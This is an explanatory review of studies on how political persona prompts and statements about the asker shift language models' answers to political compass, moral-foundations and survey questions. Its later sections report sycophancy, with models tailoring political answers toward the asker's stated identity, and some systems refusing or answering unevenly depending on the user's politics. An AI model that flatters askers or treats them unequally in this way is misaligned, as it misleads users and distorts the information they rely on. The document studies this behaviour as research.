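- **Robustness** describes stability within one persona. For every persona and question, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the ten ratings. They averaged these standard deviations and took the inverse, so a robustness of 10 means that repeated ratings typically vary by 0.1 points.
- **Susceptibility** describes variation across personas. For every question, the researchers calculated each persona's average rating and then the standard deviation of those averages. Susceptibility is the mean of these standard deviations over the 30 questions.

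| Model family | Robustness | Typical noise, in points | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 92–108 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 10–28 | 0.04–0.10 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT | 10–14 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama | 4.4–4.6 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 3.3–4.1 | 0.25–0.31 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77–0.92 |

Claude models were by far the most consistent from run to run, but personas shifted their answers about as much as they shifted other models' answers. In all 15 models, the variation across personas was more than twice the noise, so the personas had real effects. A small shift of 0.1 points on one question, however, would be clear in a single pair of Claude runs but hidden by noise in a single pair of Grok runs.

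Model family explained about 96% of the variation in robustness (measured on a logarithmic scale) but had no significant effect on susceptibility. The researchers infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, and that susceptibility comes mainly from the text used in pre-training. This explanation is a hypothesis, because the study covered only six families and did not directly test training methods.

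The 100 personas weren't pairs of progressives and conservatives, and the researchers didn't compare them with matching groups of people. The study therefore can't show whether one political persona shifts a model's answers more than the other, or matches real people more closely. It does provide a baseline for studies that measure these differences. Münker's results, for instance, suggest that political labels can add noise. Across the seven models for which he reports it, the variance between repeated answers averaged 0.15 without a persona, 0.18 for liberals, 0.24 for conservatives and 0.37 for moderates. The conservative figure depends heavily on Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and some models' answers varied less with a conservative persona than without one.

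### Moral dilemmas

A persona might affect a model's decisions differently from its answers to questionnaires about principles. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-known set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car can't avoid killing someone, and the respondent chooses which of two groups to save. The groups differ in attributes such as age, sex, number, social status and whether they are obeying the law. Millions of people worldwide have answered these dilemmas, and many also reported their politics and other characteristics.

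The researchers generated 10,000 dilemmas and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model. The political prompts were "You are a progressive person" and "You are a conservative person", each followed by an instruction to mirror that persona's knowledge and abilities. Other pairs of personas differed in age, gender, education, income, religion or culture. The researchers calculated how much each of nine attributes changed a character's chance of survival, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then treated the nine numbers as coordinates and measured the straight-line distance between opposite personas.

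Real conservatives and progressives are 0.12 apart on this measure, less than older and younger people (0.33) or men and women (0.27). The political personas were 0.48 apart in GPT-4o, 0.81 in GPT-3.5 and 0.53 in Llama 2. Politics had the largest distance in GPT-4o, followed by religion at 0.21. In Llama 2, the distances for gender and religion were slightly larger than the distance for politics.

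Kim and colleagues call the strong effect of the political label "partisan sorting", a term from political science for how people's social identities come to line up with their party. Here it means that a political label alone changed decisions that, among real people, have little to do with politics. For example, GPT-4o favoured people of higher social status by default and as a conservative, but people of lower status as a progressive. The researchers suggest that this could be a form of political sycophancy. Role-play is a simpler description, because a persona prompt includes nothing about the user's views.

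The gap between two personas doesn't show whether one shifted the model's answers more than the other, but the study also compared each persona with real people, and the progressive persona was not consistently closer. GPT-4o's choices were 1.16 away from those of real progressives and 0.90 away from those of real conservatives. GPT-3.5 was slightly closer as a progressive (0.99 against 1.08), and Llama 2 was slightly closer as a conservative (1.17 against 1.26). The Llama 2 results are unreliable because the model gave a clear choice in only 7% of dilemmas as a conservative and 36% as a progressive, compared with 93% without a persona. Even without Llama 2, the results suggest that models' poorer imitation of conservatives on questionnaires may not extend to other moral tasks.

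Progressive and conservative personas also differ in the expected directions on everyday dilemmas. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four models 131 interpersonal conflicts on which human readers disagreed, and asked who was more to blame. They used 500 personas that combined a political position with age, gender, country, social class and personality. Politics and personality had the strongest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right personas most. Conservative personas placed more value on the binding foundations, and liberal ones on care and fairness. The human ratings weren't broken down by the raters' politics, so they can't show which side the models portrayed more accurately.

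### From moral values to political answers

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, reversed the usual design by giving 12 models a moral value instead of a political label and then having them take the Political Compass Test. In the main version, the prompt presented a set of questionnaire answers as the model's own moral outlook, with every item for a value marked either "agree" or "disagree". They therefore measured the shift between rejecting a value and endorsing it, not from the default run.

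The average shifts below are on axes from −10 to 10. A negative shift is a move toward the economic left or social libertarianism.

| Value endorsed instead of rejected | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 |
| Purity | +0.61 | +4.83 |

The five foundations relate to the models' political answers in the same directions as they do in people. Care and fairness moved the economic answers most, while the binding foundations mainly moved the social ones, a difference that a single left–right score would miss. The effect of authority was the most consistent, with shifts in similar directions across all 12 models.

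The wording of the role also affected the results. For authority, the shift on the social axis was 6.80 when the profile was the model's own, 7.53 when the model predicted another person's answers, and 9.28 when it played a political strategist trying to attract a voter with that profile. Prompting a model to appeal to conservatives may therefore produce more extreme answers than prompting it to be a conservative.

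These numbers aren't evidence of unequal shifts between progressive and conservative personas. Some of the large leftward movement probably comes from the unnatural starting point of rejecting every statement about care. Hardly any human group does this, and even real conservatives rate care above 3 out of 5.

The only evidence on how closely the models match real people covers two other ethical outlooks, which Yuan and colleagues tested on 100 recruited people, with 30 in each group they compared. People who endorsed utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most overall benefit, were 0.77 points further right economically and 1.86 points more authoritarian than people who rejected it. The models shifted by 2.35 and 1.95 points, about three times the economic difference but close to the social one. People who endorsed deontology, which judges actions by duties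 and rules, were 1.34 points further left economically and 1.52 points less authoritarian than people who rejected it. The models shifted in the same directions by 1.49 and 0.68 points, close to the economic difference but less than half the social one.

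## Political questionnaires answered under left and right personas

Political questionnaires place a model on one or two axes, so left and right shifts are easier to compare than they are across five moral foundations. In most experiments, the right-wing persona shifts the answers further than the left-wing one. Models vary widely in how far past the middle their answers move under the right-wing persona.

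### ChatGPT measured against its own personas

*More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023), an early study with this design, compared ChatGPT's default answers with those it gave when impersonating each political side. Motoki and colleagues asked the same questions 100 times, in a new random order each round, and found a lean toward the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in the United Kingdom. The University of East Anglia dates the work to spring 2023. The study did not set out to find the cause of the lean, though the university mentioned biased training data and the algorithm itself as possible sources.

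This method's weak point is that it compares the model's default answers with the model's own portrayals of progressives and conservatives. Suppose a model's default answers average 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, halfway between real progressives at 2.0 and real conservatives at 4.0. If its progressive persona scores 2.0 but its conservative persona scores 4.8, the default is 1.0 from the progressive persona and 1.8 from the conservative one. The model would appear to lean left, although only its portrayal of conservatives is wrong.

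### 200,000 personas with a political label

Bernardelle and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, with seven open-weight (downloadable) models and 200,000 personas. They compared each persona's answers when labelled "a left leaning libertarian" or "a right leaning authoritarian" with its answers without a label. Using the same persona as the baseline matters because the descriptions have political associations of their own. Without a label, personas connected with business gave more right-wing economic answers than average, and personas connected with history gave more left-wing ones.

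The table shows the average shifts. Both axes run from −10 to 10, and positive shifts are toward the economic right or social authoritarianism.

| Model | Left label, economic | Left label, social | Right label, economic | Right label, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.68 | −1.25 | +1.42 | +2.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.74 | −0.95 | +4.52 | +3.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.83 | −0.40 | +1.59 | +1.36 |
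| Zephyr-7B | +1.12 | −1.09 | +1.82 | +1.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.02 | −1.90 | +4.67 | +7.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.90 | −1.89 | +5.20 | +6.87 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −1.77 | −2.35 | +5.55 | +6.88 |

On the social axis, the right-authoritarian label had 1.7 to 3.9 times the effect of the left label in all seven models. On the economic axis, it had three to six times the effect in the four models that moved left under the left label. The three largest models also moved much further toward authoritarianism than any of the small ones. Bernardelle and colleagues caution against treating this as a general effect of model size, because large and small models may also differ in their post-training.

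Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Qwen2.5-7B moved to the right on economics when their personas were labelled left leaning. The left label moved Qwen2.5-7B further right than the right label did, so its "left leaning" personas ended up 1.24 points to the right of its "right leaning" ones. A ratio of shift sizes alone would not show this reversal.

Bernardelle and colleagues don't identify a cause. One plausible explanation is the word "libertarian", which in American usage usually describes a supporter of free markets. A small model might respond to that word and not to "left leaning". The social results fit this explanation, since all three models moved toward the libertarian end as instructed. They fit less well with the label merely making the answers more random. These models start mostly in the left-libertarian quarter, so random answers would move them toward the centre on both axes, away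 from the libertarian end. The study didn't use "left leaning" alone, which would test the explanation directly.

### How stable the compass positions are

The researchers also used 20,000 of the personas to check how much the wording of the prompt matters. In one test, they changed the order of the four answer options. In another, they rewrote the instruction in three ways, for example by opening with "You are" and the persona. They combined several measures of change into a stability score, where 1 means no change.

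Reordering the options mostly affected the smaller models. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.93, though the small Zephyr-7B (0.89) was steadier than Llama-3.3-70B (0.80). Larger models no longer had an advantage when the researchers reworded the instruction. Scores then ranged from 0.54 for Mistral-7B to 0.80 for both Qwen models, and the two large Llama models scored 0.68 and 0.64.

In the three large models, rewording moved the average position by at most 0.62 points on either axis. The right label's shifts, of 4.67 points or more, were much larger. The left label's shifts are harder to distinguish from the effects of rewording, because Llama-3.3-70B moved 0.90 points to the left on economics under the label and 0.45 points, in one direction or the other, when the wording changed. In Mistral-7B, rewording moved the social score by an average of 1.51 points, more than the left label did. These tests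 covered only unlabelled personas, so they don't establish whether the asymmetry between the labels would persist with different wording. A check with 20,000 personas from a different collection, Nemotron-Personas-USA, again produced mostly left-libertarian answers, but it also covered only unlabelled personas.

Bernardelle and colleagues also ran the experiment on a commercial model, GPT-5.1, with its reasoning mode turned off and only 100 personas. The right-authoritarian label again produced a visibly larger shift. They treat this result as exploratory because they tested one model from one company and compared the results visually.

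The study has several other limits. The personas don't represent any real population, all the prompts were in English, and the models had to choose one of four answers without qualifying it. The models may also have seen the Political Compass statements during training, because the test has long been online. The labels are deliberately extreme because the aim was to find out how far the models can move, not to imitate ordinary users. Each label also combines an economic position with a social one, so the experiment can't show which half of "right leaning authoritarian" caused the larger shift.

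### Personas named after American parties

Party labels avoid the ambiguity of "libertarian". In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) selected six liberal and six conservative statements from earlier work with the Political Compass and asked ChatGPT to rate each one 100 times, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The Democratic persona believed in more government services, and the Republican persona in fewer services and a freer market.

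| Statements | Default run | Democratic persona | Republican persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 2.15 | 1.94 | 0.36 |
| Conservative | −1.52 | −2.29 | 0.19 |

The Republican persona had a much larger effect than the Democratic one. It moved both scores by about 1.7 or 1.8 points, while the Democratic persona moved the conservative score by 0.77 and had a small, statistically insignificant effect on the liberal score. Even so, answers under the Republican persona did not, on average, accept the conservative statements or reject the liberal ones.

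On the conservative statements, ChatGPT's answers as a Republican averaged near zero because it switched between extremes that roughly balanced, not because its answers were moderate. Their standard deviation was 2.92 on a scale from −3 to +3, where the maximum is 3 and occurs only if half the answers are at each end. A standard deviation that high means at least nine in ten answers were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".

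The persona prompt may partly explain why the Republican persona scored near the midpoint. It described a Republican's view of government services and markets, but the questionnaire also covered social issues, including the claim that no one can feel naturally homosexual. Many real Republicans would reject that claim, so a faithful Republican persona wouldn't necessarily score close to +3. Without real Republicans' answers to the same statements, it is unclear whether the persona should have scored further from the midpoint.

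Dong and several of the same co-authors repeated the experiment on four models in *Persona Setting Pitfall* (Dong, Chin and colleagues, 2024). The Republican persona again had the larger effect in every model. The table below shows each persona's average shift toward its own party across the two sets of statements. The headroom columns show each persona's total movement on both sets divided by the room it had to move. The figures for Gemini and Llama are approximate because some statements got no usable answers.

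| Model | Shift, Democratic persona | Shift, Republican persona | Headroom used, Democratic | Headroom used, Republican | Republican persona's score on conservative statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 2.7 | 70% | 54% | +0.90 |
| ChatGPT | 0.6 | 2.4 | 60% | 48% | +0.19 |
| Gemini | 0.3 | 1.8 | 28% | 36% | −0.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.1 | 1.8 | 63% | 42% | −0.45 |

Only GPT-4o gave clearly conservative answers as a Republican. Gemini and Llama still disagreed with the conservative statements on average, though less than by default. As a share of the room left to move on the scale, the Democratic persona shifted answers further than the Republican one in three of the four models. That ranking is not robust, because the same calculation on the earlier study's data reverses it for ChatGPT, with a shift of 24% as a Democrat and 36% as a Republican.

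By default, GPT-4o supported the liberal statements 3.96 points more strongly than the conservative ones. Under the Republican persona, it supported the conservative statements 1.44 points more strongly. The researchers describe this persona as a way to reduce bias, and the gap did shrink, but it also changed direction. GPT-4o was answering as a somewhat inconsistent Republican rather than neutrally.

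### Both party identities in one prompt

The follow-up also included a prompt that told the model it was both a Democrat and a Republican and gave both descriptions. The researchers ran it twice, once with each identity first, and averaged the results so that the order favored neither side.

This design helps to separate two explanations of the larger Republican shift. The model's default answers are further from the Republican position, which could by itself produce a larger shift when each persona is used alone. Conservative instructions may also affect the model more strongly. If they do, combining them with a liberal instruction of similar length and form should still move the answers well to the right of the default.

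| GPT-4o | Liberal statements | Conservative statements |
|---|---|---|
| Default run | 2.43 | −1.53 |
| Democratic persona | 2.84 | −2.54 |
| Republican persona | −0.54 | 0.90 |
| Both identities | 2.03 | −1.56 |
| Both, if the two shifts simply added up | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Both, if the identity in one fixed place always won | 1.15 | −0.82 |

With both identities in the prompt, GPT-4o answered almost as it does by default, and the large shift under the Republican persona nearly disappeared. The last two rows, calculated from the separate persona scores, show that the two personas' shifts were not additive and that the model wasn't just following whichever identity came first or last. ChatGPT behaved similarly, scoring 1.72 on the liberal statements and −1.80 on the conservative ones.

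These numbers could mean that the two instructions cancelled out and left the default, or that the Democratic instruction dominated. GPT-4o's scores support the first explanation, because its score on the conservative statements was almost exactly the default and a full point from the Democratic persona's. Either way, the result is evidence against the idea that conservative instructions are inherently more powerful, but it is limited because it comes from two models and a contradictory prompt that few people would write.

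### Separating economics from authority

Testing all four pairings of economic and social positions can show whether the asymmetry comes from the economic half of a label such as "right-authoritarian", the social half or the two together. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Navigating the digital spectrum* with eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They gave the models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages and sampled 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and option order for each model, persona and level of numerical precision.

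Each statement was scored by whether the model's most probable answer fell on the persona's side of the axis. Random answering gives 50%, after a correction for the imbalance between social statements on which agreement is the authoritarian answer and those on which it is the libertarian answer. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored 50% under every persona. Its position near the centre of the compass therefore reflects a failure to respond to the statements' content rather than moderate politics.

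The table shows averages across the other seven models. It compares the share of answers on the persona's side with the share of default answers on that side.

| Persona | Economic: default → persona | Change | Social: default → persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 62% → 70% | +8 | 63% → 79% | +16 |
| Authoritarian left | 62% → 74% | +12 | 37% → 48% | +11 |
| Libertarian right | 38% → 68% | +30 | 63% → 63% | 0 |
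| Authoritarian right | 38% → 62% | +24 | 37% → 67% | +30 |

On economics, the right-wing personas changed far more answers than the left-wing ones, whether they were authoritarian or libertarian. On the social axis, the instruction to be authoritarian changed 30 points' worth of answers when combined with right-wing economics, but only 11 when combined with left-wing economics. A general readiness to follow right-wing or authoritarian instructions can't explain that difference. These figures count only switches between agreeing and disagreeing, so they miss shifts from "agree" to "strongly agree". They probably understate the effect of the libertarian-left persona, which made the larger models' answers more extreme.

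Debevc and colleagues conclude that the authoritarian-left persona is the clearest case of models following an instruction only in part. Models given this persona reliably gave left-wing economic answers, but their social answers were about evenly divided between authoritarian and libertarian. The social answers were more authoritarian than the default ones, but only Gemma 3 27B's moved past the middle, and only slightly.

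Refusals don't explain why models playing an authoritarian leftist gave libertarian answers to social statements. When the models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, an automatic search found refusals in only 0.04% of their explanations for these statements. The models instead justified their libertarian answers in character. Gemma 3 27B, for example, rejected a claim of racial superiority on grounds of socialist equality and class solidarity. In response to the maxim "an eye for an eye", it argued for reforming offenders and tackling the conditions that lead people to break the law.

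Debevc and colleagues can't tell whether the cause is training data, safety training or the questionnaire, but these examples give good reason to suspect the questionnaire. Its social axis combines obedience to authority with views on race, religion, sex and punishment. A communist who favours a one-party state could well take the libertarian side on several of those, so the model would score low on authoritarianism even if it portrayed the persona sensibly.

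The size of the economic asymmetry also depends heavily on a model's default score. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 by default, −7.42 with a Marxist persona and +6.94 with a laissez-faire persona. The rightward shift was about twice as large as the leftward one (9.67 against 4.69), but the two persona scores were almost equally far from the centre.

### Commercial models under stronger prompts

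To address the same problem, Bućan and colleagues wrote separate personas for each axis in their audit. They tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4.3, with each persona at three strengths. The right-wing economic persona moved the models further (displacement), while the left-wing one brought them closer to its target (proximity).

Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the most radical left persona than under the next milder one. The researchers can't say whether the cause is a limit built in during training, the wording of the prompt or the questionnaire. A study that uses only the most radical left persona may therefore underestimate how far left a model's answers can go.

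A prompt can also shift answers just by making a model take sides. This questionnaire had a neutral option, and in the default run the share of neutral answers ranged from 6.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 81.6% for Qwen3.6 Max. Under the radical left persona, the average share fell from 37.9% to 1.9%. Part of each measured shift is therefore a move from abstaining to answering, and frequent abstention gives a model a central default score even if its opinions aren't moderate. Prompt length did not explain the shifts, at least in DeepSeek, the only model checked. A non-political persona of similar length moved it 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the four most extreme political personas.

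Bućan and colleagues then tested personas that combined an economic position with a position on government, with five runs per model. Unlike the Political Compass, their questionnaire scores government authority separately from social tradition. Qwen, Grok, GPT-5 and Kimi reached all four combinations of economics and government, including the authoritarian left. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed much closer to the middle. Although the personas included no position on tradition, all seven models moved into the traditional half of that axis under the authoritarian-right persona and stayed in the progressive half under the authoritarian-left one.

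Several models can portray an authoritarian leftist, but they portray one who is socially progressive, which supports the suspicion about the Political Compass. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two studies tested different models and some statements in the second questionnaire also count toward more than one axis. Even so, all seven models came 5.8 to 12.9 points closer to the familiar pairings of left with progressive and right with traditional than to the reverse pairings.

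### Three kinds of result

The experiments fall into three groups. A model can belong to more than one group because the size of a shift in its answers is separate from the position the shift leads to.

| Result | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| The conservative or right-wing persona moves the answers further | All seven models of Bernardelle and colleagues on the social axis; all four models in *Persona Setting Pitfall*; the economic results of Debevc and colleagues and Bućan and colleagues |
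| It moves them further but stops short of clearly conservative answers | ChatGPT in *I Am Not Them*; Gemini and Llama 2 in *Persona Setting Pitfall* |
| There is no clear difference, or the answer depends on the measure | Gemma 3 1B, which responds to neither side; Qwen2.5-7B on economics, where both labels push right; the comparisons by share of headroom in *Persona Setting Pitfall* |

The first group is the largest and includes both small open-weight models and commercial ones. The models in the second group all date from 2023. Later models more often give clearly conservative answers. Under the strongest authoritarian persona, for example, all seven models tested by Bućan and colleagues finished on the authoritarian side of the government axis. Older models could shift a long way in the conservative direction and still give answers that were neutral or mildly liberal on average, whereas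 newer models with the same one-sided ratio can be about equally extreme under both personas.

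## Telling the model who is asking

A persona prompt such as "You are a conservative" is an instruction to answer as a conservative, whereas an asker cue such as "I am a conservative" only gives information about the asker. In principle, then, persona prompts measure how a model plays a part, and asker cues measure accommodation, which is how far its answers shift toward the asker's presumed beliefs.

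Accommodation matters in ordinary use because people often reveal their politics without wanting tailored answers. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), which studies environmental attitudes using both kinds of prompt, notes that a model can also get personal details from custom instructions or its memory of earlier sessions.

Perez and colleagues (2022) provided the early evidence in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. When users introduced themselves before asking a question, models tended to give the answer the user would prefer. According to Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Perez and colleagues also found signs that reinforcement learning from human feedback can strengthen this tendency. Wei and colleagues later found more of it in larger and instruction-tuned models, including on political questions where the prompt identified the user as liberal or conservative.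 The usual explanation, given by Timoneda (2026) in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, is that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings rewards agreement.

This is a problem for political audits, because an auditor is also an asker.

### Changing only the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether audits pick up this kind of accommodation. In April 2026, they put 1,643 questions from the Political Compass Test, Pew's typology quiz and the American Trends Panel to six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. For 1,540 of the panel questions, they knew how Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning Americans had answered.

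In the default run, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. On the panel questions, Törnberg and Schimmel calculated the Wasserstein distance from each model's answer to each party's answers. The models were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of the questions.

The researchers then kept the 500 panel questions on which the parties differ most, along with the other two instruments. They asked each question again under several conditions, changing only the sentence before it. The table shows the range across the six models on the 500 panel questions.

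| Condition | Sentence before the question | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive cue | "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question" | 85–93% |
| Default run | none | 70–77% |
| Conservative cue | "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" | 14–43% |

Under the conservative cue, all six models were closer to Republicans on most questions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest, to 14–15%. On the Political Compass, where scores run from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47. Only GPT-4o stayed left of centre on that test, moving from −1.12 to −0.50.

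Results with other cues suggest that the models were responding to the asker's politics and not just to an extra sentence. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, the share changed by no more than five percentage points in any model. Claiming to work at the progressive Center for American Progress or the conservative Heritage Foundation, both think tanks, produced the same pattern as the party cues, but a weaker one.

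### How unequal the two shifts are

The headline ratio of 8 to 1 compares changes in two different distances. The progressive cue moved answers 0.010 closer to those of Democrats, while the conservative cue moved them 0.081 closer to those of Republicans. The ratio of about 13 to 1 comes from a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences between questions and between language models, and uses only the distance to Democrats. Over four runs, the progressive shift in that distance was about zero.

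Under the progressive cue, the share of questions with answers closer to Democrats than to Republicans rose by 10 to 17 points, so a progressive shift of zero doesn't mean the cue had no effect. Because the Wasserstein distance has a floor, an answer that was already typical of Democrats can move further left without getting closer to them. It does get further from Republicans, which can change which party is closer. In the four-run average, the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 even moved slightly away from Democrats under the progressive cue.

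The asymmetry looks much smaller when each change in the share is compared with the largest change possible in that direction. The midpoints of the published ranges are 73.5% for the default run, 89% for the progressive cue and 28.5% for the conservative cue. The progressive cue therefore raised the share by 15.5 of a possible 26.5 points (58%), while the conservative cue lowered it by 45 of a possible 73.5 points (61%). These figures are rough approximations from the midpoints, not results that Törnberg and Schimmel report.

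| Measure | Progressive cue | Conservative cue | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to the asker's own party | 0.010 | 0.081 | 8 |
| Change in distance to Democrats, mixed model | −0.011 | +0.147 | 13 |
| Change in share closer to Democrats | +15.5 points | −45 points | 2.9 |
| Change in the log-odds of that share | +1.07 | −1.94 | 1.8 |
| Share of headroom used | 58% | 61% | about 1 |

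Headroom is more meaningful here than on most scales, because a model would be closer to Democrats on 100% of the questions if it exactly reproduced their answers and on none if it reproduced Republicans' answers. The near-equality holds only for the midpoints. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 used about 80% of their headroom under the conservative cue, while the least responsive model used about 40%.

Törnberg and Schimmel respond to the ceiling objection by arguing that the asymmetry also appears in the raw shares, so it isn't an artifact of the distance measure. That is correct, but the raw shares have a ceiling too, and they describe the progressive shift as "compressed against the ceiling". Their results establish that a conservative asker changes more answers than a progressive one, but not that the models are more willing to accommodate conservatives.

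Random variation is a less serious concern. The asymmetry in distance to Democrats was almost the same whether the researchers averaged four runs or turned randomness off, and it was positive in every model both times. A test that treats each model as a single observation gives p = 0.031, the smallest value possible with six models.

### Accommodation as an explanation of the left lean

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that part of the default left lean is itself accommodation. On this account, the model treats a bare survey question as coming from an academic or pollster who wants a left-wing answer, and gives one. A progressive cue would then change little because the default answers already suit a progressive audience.

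Before each model answered the 30 most partisan panel questions, the researchers asked it which option the asker wanted to hear. In the default run, the models named the option most distinctive of Democrats 75% of the time and the one most distinctive of Republicans 11% of the time. They named the Democratic option 87% of the time under the progressive cue and 19% under the conservative cue. In a separate test, the models described the likely asker in their own words. In 94% of 353 descriptions, they described a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, usually citing the multiple-choice format.

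The 75% figure is suggestive, but it has another possible explanation. A model that treats the Democratic answer as correct might also report that the asker wants it, because people who ask questions usually want correct answers. The model's lean would then cause the expectation it reports, not the other way round. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that models' accounts of their reasoning can be unreliable, and treat the replies only as evidence of how the models interpret the prompt.

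Another of their results fits the accommodation account less well. When the models rated the default asker's ideology from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, near the midpoint. Tailoring answers to someone that close to the centre would be unlikely to produce strongly Democratic ones.

The researchers also tried askers who weren't academics: an ordinary American answering a survey, a retiree filling one in, and a student doing civics homework. The "ordinary American" cue moved the answers away from Democrats by 0.035, about 7% of the conservative cue's effect on the same questions. The retiree cue had a similar effect, and the student cue had almost none. The models differed, with GPT-5 moving 0.143 under the "ordinary American" cue, about 22% of its shift under the conservative one. The first two cues should have removed much of the left lean if it came mainly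 from the models assuming that a liberal academic was asking, so these results suggest that most of the lean has another source. Accommodation may still explain part of it, and more in some models than in others.

Among the six models, those that leaned further left by default moved further right under the conservative cue (r = 0.80) and moved less under the progressive cue (r = −0.79). The researchers see this as another sign of accommodation, because a model with firm left-wing views should resist a conservative asker.

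With only six models, this is weak evidence. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation at roughly −0.03 to 0.98. The default score is also part of both variables, since a shift is the cued score minus the default score. If default and cued scores were unrelated but varied equally, the default would still correlate with the size of the difference at about 0.71. Even a real correlation would not distinguish accommodating the asker from playing a role. In either case, models that end up in roughly the same place under a conservative cue must move further if they start further left.

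Törnberg and Schimmel's wording of the cue may have led the model to role-play. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" grammatically describes the asker, but it opens with the same words as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican, so a model might treat it as a persona prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the default run contains no such instruction and still produces the 75% expectation, and that the correlation fits accommodation better than obedience. They accept that instruction-following "almost certainly contributes". The think-tank cues are better evidence that misreading isn't the whole explanation, because "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation" is hard to mistake for an instruction and still moved answers to the right.

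### When the user's politics are part of a biography or a conversation

Other ways of telling the model who is asking don't consistently produce a larger conservative shift. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put short biographies before questions from American, British and Australian election surveys. A typical one describes a Black man in his forties with a secondary education who is "liberal" or "conservative". They combined ideology, race, gender, age and education into 2,700 profiles. Stated ideology had by far the largest effect of the five attributes in every model they analysed.

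The table shows how far each label shifts answers on a five-point scale, compared with a biography that describes the user as ideologically neutral. Positive numbers are shifts toward the side associated with liberal biographies.

| Model | Liberal user | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | +0.59 | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.52 | −0.63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.90 | −0.57 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.51 | −0.61 |
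| Mistral Large | +0.71 | −0.26 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | +0.87 | −0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.46 | −0.16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.51 | −0.17 |

The liberal label had the larger effect in six of the eight models. The choice of baseline may account for some of this, because a neutral biography isn't the same as a default run. Across the eight models, the effects average 0.63 for the liberal label and 0.41 for the conservative one, and they would be equal if the baseline were 0.11 points closer to the liberal side. The questions also covered topics such as the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, on which American party lines may not predict people's views well. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that conservative askers always move models further.

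In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users revealed their views gradually, as people might in a normal conversation. It covered 7,500 conversations with six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In the abortion conversations, the user expressed a view over several turns, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models scored the replies from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda counted a reply as a refusal if the system took no position of its own, even if it discussed both sides at length.

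Of the six models, only GPT-5.5 answered often enough to compare shifts reliably. Its answers averaged 6.79 when the user had revealed nothing, 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. It therefore shifted about 1.6 points for liberal users and 2.0 for conservative users, far from a ratio of 8 to 1. As a share of the room left on the scale in each direction, the liberal shift was larger (50% against 29%).

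The other systems refused between 76% and 100% of the time on abortion, and some refused certain users more than others. Claude took a position in 35% of replies to strongly conservative users but only 3% of replies to everyone else. Grok refused all groups at similar rates, but when it answered, it sided with conservative users and gave liberal users centrist or mildly restrictive answers. Discarding refusals in an audit would hide Claude's unequal treatment, and scoring them as centrist would make most of these systems look moderate. Estimates of accommodation are also less certain for systems that refuse often; Claude's estimate, for example, relies on 65 answers.

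All six systems moved toward the user's stated preference on a deliberately trivial question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the refusals on political topics weren't due to an inability to accommodate the user. Timoneda concludes that this restraint is a policy that developers choose or that emerges from training.

### Identity and opinion have separate effects

Törnberg and Schimmel gave the asker a political identity, while Timoneda's users stated opinions. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied identity and opinion independently in 13 models in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 short news items on economics, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, each with evidence for both a left-wing and a right-wing view. The model had to comment on each item in up to 200 words, so it could qualify its answer, unlike in a multiple-choice survey.

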